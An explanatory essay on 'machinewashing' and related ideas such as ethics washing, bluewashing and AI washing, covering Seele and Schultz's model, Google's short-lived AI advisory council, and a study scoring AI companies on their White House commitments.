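# Machinewashing: misleading corporate claims about ethical AI

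## What does machinewashing mean, and how does it differ from ethics washing?

An organisation is machinewashing when it misleads people about how ethical its artificial intelligence (AI) is. A company might publish principles that its engineers ignore, or set up an ethics board that has no authority over products. Critics of the technology industry began using the word around the start of 2019, and researchers in business ethics later defined it formally. It has several near-synonyms that writers often use interchangeably, the best known being "ethics washing". All of these terms are modelled on "greenwashing", which means making an organisation or product look more environmentally friendly than it is.

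The biologist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 in response to hotels asking guests to reuse their towels to save water and help the planet. Reusing towels also lowered the hotels' laundry bills, and according to Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, the hotels didn't disclose that motive. This omission misled guests, even though reusing a towel does save water. Many disputes about AI ethics are similar. The company did publish the principles or appoint the panel, and the dispute is over what this leads people to believe.

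### Where the word comes from

Seele and Schultz credit Ben Wagner with coining "machinewashing" in 2018, but this looks like a mistake. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, writes about "ethics-washing" and "ethics-shopping" but never uses "machinewashing". Wagner does not claim to have coined "ethics-washing" either, and a note to the chapter's title points to a talk that Chris Marsden gave at a Cambridge conference on 29 May 2018. The chapter argues that ethics was becoming an easy alternative to government regulation, and Seele and Schultz probably had this argument in mind more than the word.

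The earliest use of "machinewashing" that they cite is in *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, a Boston Globe article by Obradovich, Powers and two other researchers from the MIT Media Lab. The article begins with the oil companies and other polluters of the late 1960s and early 1970s, which answered their critics with advertising campaigns that presented them as friends of the earth. The researchers suggest that technology companies may be doing the same. Google had posted seven AI principles, the first of which was "Be Socially Beneficial". Microsoft had published a book, *The Future Computed*, that called for a "human-centered approach" to AI, and had started a programme for developers working on humanitarian needs. The German software company SAP had appointed an AI ethics panel that included a theologian, a political scientist and a bioethicist.

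Seele and Schultz date the article to 2019, but its four writers mention the 2018 election and write that Google posted its principles "earlier this year", which it did in June 2018. They probably wrote the piece in the last weeks of 2018, and the newspaper probably ran it soon after New Year.

They accuse some of these campaigns of creating "the surface illusion of positive change without the verifiable reality". By this standard, a company is open to criticism if outsiders cannot verify that anything has changed, even if nobody can show that it has deceived anyone. That is a lower bar than the later academic definition sets, and it suits a newspaper warning better than a finding against a particular firm. Google, Microsoft and SAP had all done the things the article describes, but listing those things does not establish that the companies' practice fell short.

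### The 2022 definition

Seele and Schultz wanted a concept that researchers could study and eventually measure. They built a five-part model around it, but the definition doesn't depend on the model.

The definition starts with "a strategy that organizations adopt". The word "organizations" is deliberately broad. Seele and Schultz associate machinewashing closely, but not exclusively, with technology firms, so a bank or a ministry could do it too. The word "strategy" implies intent. Deliberateness is one of the core assumptions they list about machinewashing, as it is for greenwashing, so a company that publishes a wrong fairness figure because of an analyst's mistake is not machinewashing.

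Machinewashing is a strategy of "misleading behavior (communication and/or action)" about ethical AI or algorithmic systems. Actions matter because much of corporate ethics is symbolic action, visible steps that signal commitment but need not change practice. Seele and Schultz mention ethics boards, in-house philosophers, working groups and partnerships with outside bodies, particularly when these produce no meaningful results.

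Seele and Schultz borrow from the greenwashing literature the idea that greenwash is "truly in the eye of the beholder" and depends on the overall impression a claim leaves. This is hard to reconcile with the word "strategy" in the definition, because strategy concerns what the organisation intends, not what the audience comes to think. The definition doesn't clearly cover a cynical campaign that fools nobody, or a sincere one that leaves customers with a badly wrong idea of how a system treats them. Anyone who wants to count instances of machinewashing will have to choose whether to judge them by intent or by effect.

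Under Seele and Schultz's definition, an organisation can mislead with words, such as vague promises of "trustworthy" AI or privacy policies in legal jargon that ordinary users cannot follow. It can also mislead with visuals, including show robots and seals of certification that nobody adequately controls, or by leaving out some or all of the relevant information. The most unusual part of the definition is that an organisation can mislead through "the underlying algorithm of AI itself". Here they have in mind systems that imitate humans, present biased information or obscure who is responsible for a decision, and software updates that silently change what a system does. A chatbot that passes for a person certainly misleads people, but it is less clear that it misleads them about *ethics*. One of their examples, a warning that users may misread real-time data and make bad decisions, describes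 a faulty product better than a false claim of virtue.

The final sentence of the definition adds that machinewashing, "going beyond greenwashing", may serve for symbolic actions such as "(covert) lobbying and prevention of stricter regulation". It is strange to call lobbying symbolic, since it aims to influence actual laws. It also doesn't obviously go beyond greenwashing, because Seele and Schultz's list of greenwashing practices already includes open and covert lobbying. Still, this clause matters most for the comparison with ethics washing, where the complaint is often entirely about resistance to regulation.

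### Ethics washing and bluewashing

The term "ethics washing" became well known largely through a dispute in Brussels. The European Commission had asked 52 experts, including the University of Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger, to write ethics guidelines for AI. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, report that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition and covert AI systems. Industry members of the group pushed to remove the term "red lines", and the version that the Commission presented on 8 April 2019 contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable". Klöver and Fanta count 23 experts from companies and three from lobbying associations, who together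 made up half the group.

Three weeks earlier, in slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) had defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates "in order to" delay, postpone, avoid, deter from or substitute for policymaking or regulation. This definition doesn't require any false statements, about products or anything else. The false impression is about government, because people see panels and guidelines and conclude that someone is dealing with the problem. Companies are the main culprits, but Klöver and Fanta report that Metzinger also blamed politicians, who sometimes cultivate such debates as a substitute for making rules.

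This explains how Metzinger could both attack and praise the guidelines. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts in *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. If ethics washing is about postponing law, good guidelines can do that as well as bad ones, perhaps better. There is some evidence of postponement. The same expert group was supposed to advise on legislation, but according to Klöver and Fanta, it broke off that discussion in November 2018 for fear of finishing the guidelines late. Digitaleurope, an industry association in the group, saw little need for stricter laws, so the delay suited it. But the delay may not have been planned, since a tight deadline would explain it just as well.

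Intent is the weak point of Metzinger's definition, because the words "in order to" make the offence depend entirely on the company's purpose. After the Technical University of Munich accepted $7.5 million from Facebook for a new AI ethics centre, Metzinger said, "Nobody believes that this is a sincere initiative by Facebook," as Times Higher Education reported in *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). His remark is evidence about Facebook's reputation rather than its purpose. Christoph Lütge, the head of the centre, replied that it had no obligation towards Facebook and that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", whatever one thinks of a company's motives. But by that standard, a centre that slowed down legislation would be a bad outcome even if its research were excellent.

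Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who sat on the same expert group, took nearly the opposite view of the guidelines. In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, Floridi (2019) welcomes them as a public standard that makes it harder to practise "ethics shopping", or picking whichever principles justify what one already does. Floridi uses a separate term, "ethics bluewashing", for making unsubstantiated or misleading claims about the ethics of digital products or services, or taking superficial measures, "in order to appear more digitally ethical than one is". Both public and private bodies can do this. It often costs a fraction of what fixing the problem would, and one common method is to set up an advisory group that is powerless or insufficiently critical.

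This definition also includes a purpose, but that purpose is to look good and has nothing to do with regulation. Because the definition covers "unsubstantiated" claims, a company that calls its system fair with no grounds for saying so is bluewashing even if the system later turns out to be fair.

Floridi treats resistance to regulation separately, as "digital ethics lobbying", which means exploiting digital ethics to delay, revise, replace or avoid "good and necessary legislation". This is close to what Metzinger calls ethics washing, except that Floridi's term applies only when the legislation is worth having. The two philosophers were therefore describing different offences, which Seele and Schultz later combined under the term "machinewashing".

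Suppose a company tells customers that its hiring software treats all applicants fairly, knows that it has never tested this, and faces no new law. This is both bluewashing and machinewashing, but Metzinger's definition does not cover it. Now suppose another company reports accurately on its own AI but pays for five years of ethics conferences to delay legislation. Metzinger would call this ethics washing, and Floridi would call it ethics lobbying. It counts as machinewashing only if one stretches "misleading" to include the conferences or treats the clause on lobbying as sufficient by itself. Floridi's separation of bluewashing from ethics lobbying seems more useful because the two accusations need different evidence. Checking the first means examining the product, while checking the second means tracing the company's spending and comparing it with the bill's timetable.

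### The reaction against the critics

Legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts that ethics washing is increasing but worries that the backlash is harming ethics. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) describes how companies have "weaponized" the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation, and how critics have responded by treating ethics itself as the fraud. Bietti calls this response "ethics bashing". It wrongly equates moral philosophy with the things companies set up in its name, such as boards, self-governance schemes and stakeholder groups.

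Bietti finds three misunderstandings behind criticism of ethics. Critics take ethics to be a communications strategy, a façade for bad behaviour. They treat philosophy as incompatible with political representation and social organising. And they dismiss moral philosophy as ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical solutions. Bietti defends ethics as a mode of inquiry, a way to question any practice and compare policies, which does not commit anyone to self-regulation. Even the argument that an ethics board is no substitute for a law is an ethical argument.

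According to Bietti, companies misrepresent ethics for advantage, while scholars and policymakers can misrepresent it through honest misunderstanding. Seele and Schultz's definition of machinewashing excludes this second kind of harm because it covers only the organisation making the claim.

| Term | Subject of the false impression | Who creates it | Does it require intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinewashing (Seele and Schultz) | How ethical an organisation's AI is | Organisations, mostly technology firms | Yes, it is a "strategy" |
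| Ethics bluewashing (Floridi) | How ethical an actor's digital products and services are | Private or public actors | Yes, to appear more ethical |
| Ethics washing (Metzinger) | Whether binding rules are on the way | Companies, sometimes politicians | Yes, to delay or replace regulation |
| Ethics bashing (Bietti) | What ethics is | Scholars and policymakers | No |

### One phenomenon or two?

Seele and Schultz never drew a firm line between machinewashing and ethics washing. In 2022 they described machinewashing as closely related to, or interchangeable with, a group of terms that included ethics washing, ethics bluewashing and "ethics theater". Their vocabulary had changed by the time they published *Digital ethicswashing* with a third author (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024). The paper systematically reviews work from several academic disciplines and uses content analysis, a method of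 coding texts by theme, to group it into five clusters: ethicswashing, ethics bashing, policymaking and regulation, watchdogs, and academia.

To connect the clusters, they propose a "process-perception-outcome" framework, which separates how organisations go about ethicswashing, how people perceive it, and what results from it. This partly addresses a problem with the 2022 definition, which combined the organisation's strategy with the audience's impression. With this framework, researchers can study a campaign that fooled nobody, or a false impression that nobody planned, without first deciding whether it counts as ethicswashing. However, the framework organises the term's several meanings without choosing among them.

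The abstract of the review uses the term "ethicswashing" throughout and never "machinewashing", but it describes largely the same phenomenon. Organisations use ethics as an instrument, through misleading communication, to create the impression of ethical AI, and the abstract still compares this to greenwashing. The review therefore treats the two as essentially one thing under the more popular name. However, the earlier description of machinewashing also covered misleading action, while the new one mentions only misleading communication and adds that no substantive ethical theory, argument or application is in place, or that no ethicists are involved. Taken strictly, that addition would exclude a company that employed serious ethicists and then ignored them, which is one of the cases critics complain about most.

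The change of name probably just follows usage. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt, then interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, assumes that most people now know the term "ethics-washing", which can't be said of "machinewashing". The older word, "machinewashing", still has the advantage of naming a misleading claim about AI without suggesting that ethics is at fault.

### AI washing

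AI washing is distinct from both machinewashing and ethics washing. It means misstating how much a product or company uses AI, or what its AI can do. Axios, in *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019), described marketing departments, founders seeking capital and overeager reporters who passed off products as AI when simple statistics or hidden people were doing the work. The standard example is a start-up whose "automated" service is actually staff typing replies. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission imposed its first civil penalties for such misleading statements, on two investment advisers. By 2026 journalists were also using the term for employers who attribute layoffs to AI when they are really cutting costs.

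Seele and Schultz open their article on machinewashing with a story from Kevin Roose's New York Times reporting on the 2019 World Economic Forum in Davos. Business leaders there praised "human-centered AI" in public while privately telling other managers, consultants and investors that they were racing to automate their own workforces, with little regard for the workers. They misstated how they meant to treat people and, if anything, played down the technology. If Metzinger is right about Facebook's purpose, the Munich centre is an example of ethics washing that involves no misstatement about either the technology or how people are treated.

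Seele and Schultz do not keep this distinction clear. They list AI washing among the terms that people use interchangeably with machinewashing, and one of their examples of machinewashing is an IBM slogan that its Watson system "is helping doctors outthink cancer, one patient at a time", which is a claim about what a machine can do. It is better to classify a claim by what it is about. Overselling a medical tool puts patients at risk and is therefore an ethical matter, but if that were enough, every false claim about a risky product would be machinewashing and the word would lose its use. Some claims are about both technology and ethics. If the start-up with the back room also promises customers that no human ever sees their messages, it misstates both its technology and its respect for their privacy.

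## How does Seele and Schultz's model work, and does the greenwashing analogy hold?

Seele and Schultz built their model by "reasoning by analogy". They match the elements of greenwashing, which researchers know well, one by one with those of the newer field of machinewashing, and look for places where the match fails. If the match is good, researchers can reasonably guess that companies machinewash for the same reasons they greenwash, but they need fresh evidence wherever it fails.

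To find where the analogy fails, they list the usual assumptions of greenwashing research, drawn mostly from the management scholar Frances Bowen, and ask whether each applies to AI. These assumptions are that greenwashing concerns what firms disclose, is deliberate, is mainly a corporate matter, helps the firm and harms society, and relates to social and environmental issues. For AI, Seele and Schultz add misleading actions to misleading disclosures, widen "firms" to organisations and change the subject matter. They keep the assumptions that the practice is deliberate and that it helps the organisation and harms society, so the model doesn't test either one.

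### The five parts

The model begins with *antecedents*, the conditions that push an organisation towards misleading people. Uncertain regulation is the most important. Where no law sets a standard, a company can make large ethical claims about its AI without risking legal charges. Activists, journalists, competitors, customers and investors add pressure. All of this carries over from greenwashing almost unchanged. In the model, attention from activists and journalists gives companies a reason to look ethical, but it also helps to expose those that only look it. Seele and Schultz don't say which effect is larger.

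The *underlying goals* are also familiar: reputation, an advantage over competitors, and legitimacy, meaning the public's acceptance that the business may continue to operate. Technology companies also want to keep control of their algorithms, their data and the debate about AI ethics. Individual managers may have their own goals, such as a promotion.

Under *practices*, the model includes five types of misleading behaviour that apply to both greenwashing and machinewashing, plus a channel specific to AI, the system itself. Seele and Schultz collected the examples in this table from other writers.

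| How an organisation misleads | Greenwashing example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Eco-friendly", with no specific meaning | "Trustworthy AI", with no specific meaning |
| Visuals | Flowers blooming from an exhaust pipe | The show robot Sophia |
| Omission | Presenting a clean-up that the law required as voluntary | Rarely mentioning the many people who label data for AI |
| Symbolic action | Efficient light bulbs from a factory that pollutes rivers | An ethics committee that depends on management for approval and money |
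| Lobbying | Advertising green credentials while new legislation is pending | Technology firms' contributions to nearly half the US Senate |
| The AI system itself | None | Blaming the driver when a semi-automated car crashes |

The examples vary in quality. Three concern IBM's Watson: its slogan about outthinking cancer, results that outsiders could not validate, and an executive's unsupported belief that it was ahead of the competition. All three are AI washing. Seele and Schultz also list as an exaggeration the computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person under a second. That was a forecast about technology, and it no longer looks exaggerated. The failure to mention data labellers is a better example, because it hides how a company's AI depends on other people's work.

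Critics accused the promoters of Sophia, a celebrity humanoid robot, of misrepresenting AI to the public and to policymakers. Researchers now use a separate word, "humanwashing", for presenting robots as humanlike in ways that mislead people about what the robots can do. Humanwashing can make a machine look cleverer than it is, as with Sophia, or more harmless, as with Boston Dynamics' popular videos of its robots dancing. Boston Dynamics developed some of its early robots with US military funding, but this is a mild case because the company labels videos of robots that it built with government money. Humanwashing can also be unintentional, whereas machinewashing is intentional by definition.

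A software update can turn the AI system itself into a means of misleading people. If a company truthfully states in January that its software doesn't use customers' locations, an update in June can make that statement false. A company can also invoke intellectual property law to keep outsiders from examining its code. But greenwashing has a close parallel, which the table omits. Volkswagen advertised diesel cars as clean while software in them detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. Volkswagen used the product itself to mislead people, without AI, so this method is probably available with software in general.

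*Manifestations* are the forms that these practices take in particular products or firms. Seele and Schultz consider published principles among the most prominent. They also mention companies that fund university institutes for AI ethics, and training for antitrust regulators and judges from several countries. Manifestations are hard to see as a separate part of the model, since an example of a practice is still a practice, and Seele and Schultz leave them out of their summary table.

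The last part of the model is *outcomes*. Outside the organisation, machinewashing may produce an ethical image, distract people from problems in the core business, and prevent or delay regulation. Inside, it may bring in money, affect how staff feel about their employer, and create a risk of backlash. The model lists preventing regulation as both a goal and an outcome, so anyone using it has to check separately whether a company that wanted to delay a law succeeded. Another listed outcome, the widening gap between high-skilled and middle-skilled workers, seems to come from automation itself, so an honest company could cause it too.

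### Google's advisory council

Seele and Schultz mention Google's short-lived AI council as a noteworthy example of machinewashing's effects inside a company, but they don't analyze it. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Kent Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, announced on 26 March 2019 that eight outsiders would consider hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness. They included Luciano Floridi, who defined ethics bluewashing that same year, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report on the discussions. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

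The antecedents are well documented. Google had dropped a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video after its employees protested, according to O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. The law was also unsettled. Google wrote in its January 2019 white paper, *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, that self-regulation and co-regulation, in which companies and public bodies share the work, would suffice "in the vast majority of instances". But it also asked governments for guidance in five areas, including safety and liability. These pressures plausibly led Google to set up the council, but that is only an inference.

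There is even less evidence about goals. Walker said he wanted "diverse perspectives to inform our work". Ben Wagner, who had published a chapter on ethics as an escape from regulation the year before, told O'Brien and Lerman that such efforts use ethics for ends like avoiding regulation. *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) suggested that the council "may" have been meant to appease right-wing critics, since Google's chief executive was meeting President Trump at about the same time. Nobody produced internal evidence for either motive. The white paper fits Wagner's reading better, but a company can prefer self-regulation and still want advice.

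As for practices, critics would call the council a symbolic action. It clearly had no power over Google. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left another AI company over its military work, said that companies setting up such powerless oversight seem to be "doing it for the press of it all". But Walker's announcement never promised the council any power. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and council member, makes the same point in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), where she describes a council that was "not an ethics board" and was never meant to have executive control. At its first meeting, the council was to spend a whole day testing the weak points of a face recognition policy that Google had drafted internally.

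Bryson had agreed to serve on the council and so had some stake in its reputation, and because it never met, nobody can say whether Google would have listened to it. Still, spending a full day on an unpublished policy would be odd if the council existed only for show. I think the evidence shows that the council was weak, but doesn't establish deception.

The manifestation is the council and its published list of names. The outcome was an employee revolt. By 1 April, 855 Google employees had signed a letter of protest, as MIT Technology Review reported, and the number later passed 2,400. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Seele and Schultz take the episode to show how machinewashing might affect employees' commitment and a company's appeal as an employer. But the employees objected mainly to James, whom they accused of making anti-trans and anti-immigrant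 statements. They weren't protesting that the council was a sham, and if anything, they thought a seat on it mattered. One wrote internally that James didn't deserve a "Google-legitimized platform".

The case fits the model easily, but a sincere council would have fitted it too. It would have had the same antecedents, stated goal and form, and it could have collapsed in the same way. The model's five parts help to organise what people know about a case, but they can't establish that it is machinewashing.

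### What sets AI apart

Seele and Schultz give seven reasons why machinewashing is more than a digital version of greenwashing:

- AI disrupts laws and social values quickly, where greenwashing emerged alongside more gradual change.
- It has uses from neurosurgery to courtrooms, so there is more to make misleading claims about.
- Few campaign groups or public bodies watch for such claims.
- The harms are less tangible. An oil spill gets more attention than a leak of private data.
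- AI systems are opaque, even to experts, and property rights often shield them from inspection.
- Their code changes, through updates and sometimes through learning while in use.
- Automated decisions can have consequences that nobody planned, which makes it harder to say who is responsible.

Some of these contrasts are stronger than others. The shortage of watchdogs has more to do with timing than with AI itself, since environmental watchdogs were once scarce too. Seele and Schultz rely on a 2019 report for this point, and by 2024 enough had been written about watchdogs for Schultz and colleagues to make them one of the five themes of their review. The contrast in tangibility depends on the examples, since carbon dioxide is invisible but a fatal crash involving a self-driving car is easy to see.

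Opacity and changing code are better reasons to distinguish machinewashing from greenwashing. An inspector can analyse a product's ingredients or visit a factory, but Seele and Schultz think it is very difficult or even impossible to assess an AI system from outside without the company's help. This is an overstatement for systems that anyone can use, because outsiders can test them without seeing the code. It is much closer to the truth for a system that a bank runs internally to score loan applicants. Even then, the difference is one of degree. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, describes the difficulty of checking claims from outside as something greenwashing and AI washing have in common.

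### When does a false claim pay?

Opacity matters most for a company's incentives. Signalling theory applies when one side knows more than the other. A company knows how it tested its hiring software, while a customer has to rely on signals such as published principles. Citing earlier work, Seele and Schultz note that a company might send a false signal "if initial financial payoffs outweigh future losses once the truth becomes known".

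That wording treats exposure as a matter of time, but some false claims never come to light. A small calculation can allow for this. The formula and the numbers are only an illustration and do not come from Seele and Schultz's article. Let B be the company's gain from a false claim, p the probability of exposure, and L the loss if exposure happens. The claim pays if

B > pL

Suppose B is 10 and L is 40. The claim is worth making if the probability of exposure is 0.2, because the expected loss is 8, but not if the probability is 0.3, because the expected loss is then 12. The break-even probability is 0.25, so a fairly small change in the chance of getting caught can reverse the decision.

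Opacity lowers p. So does changing code, because by the time anyone investigates, the system the company described may no longer exist. Intangible harms probably lower L, since people are less angry about damage they can't see. Reading the seven features this way is more useful than treating them as reasons why AI is special, because it gives several of them a definite effect that researchers could look for.

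The calculation also helps explain the double role of activists and journalists, whose attention makes exposure more likely but also makes an ethical reputation more valuable. If attention doubled both B and p in the example, to 20 and 0.4, the expected loss would rise to 16 and the company's net gain would rise from 2 to 4. More scrutiny would make the false claim *more* attractive. Nobody seems to have the real figures needed to tell whether this ever happens.

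The model simplifies how real companies behave. Exposure may wipe out the gain as well as cause a loss, and the people who write the principles may never make such a calculation. Google's council caused the company a lot of trouble even though no one exposed a false claim. Seele and Schultz leave the question of whether machinewashing benefits companies to future research.

### Where the analogy is weakest

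The greenwashing analogy is open to many criticisms. Seele and Schultz invite them, especially on the analogy's limits, and say that researchers "should not simply accept the analogy for its own sake".

One difficulty is lobbying, which Seele and Schultz already list as a greenwashing practice. The part they mark as specific to machinewashing is lobbying academia by funding research that suits the company. But this isn't new, since tobacco companies funded scientists for decades. Technology companies may just do more of it or do it better.

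The failure to settle whether to judge machinewashing by intent or by effect also causes a practical problem. Seele and Schultz propose developing a scale to measure how much machinewashing people perceive. Such a scale would measure suspicion, so a company that deceived everyone would score better than an honest company with a bad reputation. Greenwashing researchers have the same problem. In 2017 Seele and another co-author defined greenwashing partly by the outside accusation, so a deception nobody noticed would hardly count. The analogy carried this confusion over to machinewashing.

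Seele and Schultz's article is conceptual and tests no hypothesis, as they acknowledge when they call for empirical work. They claim to provide evidence of the analogy's "structural soundness and factual validity", but this consists of showing that eight theories, most of them familiar from research on greenwashing, suggest questions about machinewashing. This shows that the analogy is a fruitful source of questions, as even a bad analogy can be, but not that the answers will be the same as for greenwashing.

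Elsayed's article adds to this doubt because its analogy between greenwashing and AI washing works about as well. Calling a product "100% eco-friendly" without certification corresponds to calling ordinary rule-based software "AI-powered". Elsayed even treats ethics washing as one type of AI washing. If greenwashing resembles false claims about technology as closely as it resembles false claims about ethics, the resemblance may come from corporate exaggeration in general. Elsayed concludes that understanding the differences requires "moving beyond analogy".

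The most serious mismatch, in my view, is missing from the list of seven. Many environmental claims can be checked against a physical fact, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide a factory emits. Ethical claims often have no agreed equivalent. In its white paper, Google asked governments for help in balancing "competing goals and definitions of fairness", a request that suited the company but reflected a real difficulty. A lender's software might approve equal shares of two groups of applicants and still wrongly reject more of the good borrowers in one of them. The lender could truthfully call the software fair by the first measure while a critic truthfully called it unfair by the second. Some green claims, such as "natural", are just as vague, and regulators have responded with guidance on what companies may say. Before they could do the same for fairness, someone would have to choose between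 definitions that people reasonably disagree about.

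## How can a misleading ethical claim be told from a sincere one?

Outsiders can read what a company says about its ethics, but they rarely see what it does. Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants announces that its ethics team reviews every product before release. A year later, a journalist learns that the company released two of its forty products without a review. The announcement turned out to be wrong, but it may have been sincere. The team may have meant to review everything and then lost half its staff.

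A critic who accuses a company of machinewashing could mean that the company's ethical claim is false, that its practice doesn't match its policy, or that it meant to mislead. Each accusation needs different evidence, and a company can be guilty of one without the others.

### Three tests

Specific claims are the easiest to test for falsity. If a company says it reviews every product, anyone with a list of its releases and a log of its reviews can check, and a single unreviewed product disproves the claim. Vague claims such as "we are committed to fairness" can't be disproved this way, so they are the safest kind for a company that wants to mislead, but honest companies also make them before they have worked out the details. Testing for falsity also misses statements that are true but misleading, such as the hotels' advice about towels.

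Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does. The hiring company might truthfully say that its policy requires a review, while its engineers routinely release products without waiting for the result. An investigator would have to see the team's budget and past decisions, and learn how product managers responded to those decisions, to find this out. Decoupling doesn't require bad faith, since a company can adopt a policy sincerely and never change how it works.

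Whether a claim was meant to mislead depends on what the people behind it knew when they made it. If the head of the ethics team emailed the marketing department in March to warn that engineers were skipping reviews, and the company repeated its claim in April, an innocent explanation is hard to believe. Such emails usually reach the public only through leaks or legal proceedings. A motive alone is not enough to show intent, because nearly every company would gain from looking ethical.

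Seele and Schultz define machinewashing as a strategy, so a claim strictly qualifies only if the company intended to mislead, which outsiders can rarely establish. Most of the published evidence is about falsity and decoupling. Critics can use it to show that a company broke its own policy, which may be serious in itself, but not that it set out to deceive anyone.

### Does the ethics office have any power?

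Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, define ethics washing by behaviour rather than intent because investigators can observe behaviour. Under their definition, a company engages in ethics washing when it signals a commitment to ethics but doesn't act in ways that sufficiently match. They then ask how outsiders can tell whether a company's ethics office is merely symbolic, meaning that it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't do so.

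They argue that a symbolic office has no power, meaning that it cannot make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. To have power, an office must meet three conditions, at least to some degree, which they borrow from a 1971 theory of power inside organisations. It must help the organisation cope with uncertainty, for instance about how regulators or users will react to a product. It must be hard to replace. It must also be central, meaning that its work connects with that of other units and that the organisation's main business would quickly suffer without it.

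The hiring company's ethics team would meet the first condition if it could foresee which products would lead to complaints of discrimination, the second if nobody else at the company knew how to do this, and the third if no product could be released without its approval. The third condition, centrality, is probably the hardest to fake. Few engineers would notice if the company closed a team that only wrote an ethics newsletter, but closing a team that approves every release would stop releases until someone took over the job.

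Biddle and colleagues expect ethics offices to have this kind of power only when the company is under pressure. That pressure can come from customers, the public, governments, or people the company needs to keep, such as major investors. An office could therefore become symbolic when the pressure eases, even if its charter stays the same.

Biddle and colleagues' real example is Google's advisory council. They conclude that it was arguably not central, because closing it would not have disrupted Google's work even if it had lasted longer. This is convincing as a judgement about the council's power, but Google's announcement hadn't promised it any power. They accept that a company with a powerless office isn't necessarily ethics washing, though they consider such offices a common way of doing it.

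A powerful office doesn't prove that a company is sincere either. The office may be too small for the organisation, or the organisation may follow its rules only when convenient. In the worst case, people acting unethically take over the office and use it to hide misconduct. Suppose the hiring company's team reviewed 38 products and blocked three, which shows that it has real power. If the company's other two products skipped review because of tight deadlines, the company is still applying its ethics selectively.

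Biddle and colleagues leave open how large a mismatch must be to count as ethics washing. They suggest considering both its size and the harm it could do. By that standard, skipping the review matters less for a tool that schedules interviews than for one that rejects applicants.

The practical part of their framework is a list of questions for journalists, auditors and regulators. Has the office ever refused to approve a project? How do its budget and staff compare with those of the AI developers? Can the company fire its members, and are former employees free to criticise it? Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer such questions in good faith, so a failure to answer is a reason to suspect ethics washing. They add that this inference can be wrong, since a serious company may also answer badly. A dishonest company can also prepare good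 answers, so a record of blocked projects is better evidence than a description of the approval process.

Few companies seem likely to do well on these questions. Technology companies often talk about AI ethics but rarely give the teams responsible for it enough resources and power, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The brief is about an early empirical study of ethics work inside such companies.

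### Scoring companies against their promises

The most detailed measurement so far covers eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Fifteen companies signed them in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

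OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can do and their risks | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
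| Red-teaming, or attacking one's own models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Using AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who steals them can run it. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment because their paper scores Palantir, a data analysis company, inconsistently. Their summary lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, for an average of 17%, while their detailed results give it full marks, which raises the average to 23% but still leaves this as the weakest area.

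A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they were doing. A company might guard its model weights well and say nothing about it, because describing the defences could help thieves. It would get the same zero as a company that left its weights unprotected. Silence about rewards for reporting flaws is harder to excuse because, as Wang and colleagues point out, companies have good reason to advertise these rewards if they want people to report anything.

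High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got the maximum score for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them don't make models that produce either, so they had nothing to mark. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct seemed to contradict them.

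One indicator measured whether companies empower their trust and safety teams. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection did. The other fourteen companies' failure to do so is a good reason to ask the questions that Biddle and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't establish that their teams are symbolic.

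The study mostly measures disclosure. It comes closest to testing whether claims are false where companies said they had kept a promise. Salesforce, for example, cited its programme that rewards people for reporting flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only sharing that went beyond publication. Because the commitment was vague, this may be more a disagreement about its meaning than a false claim by Meta. The scores also can't show whether signing changed what any company did.

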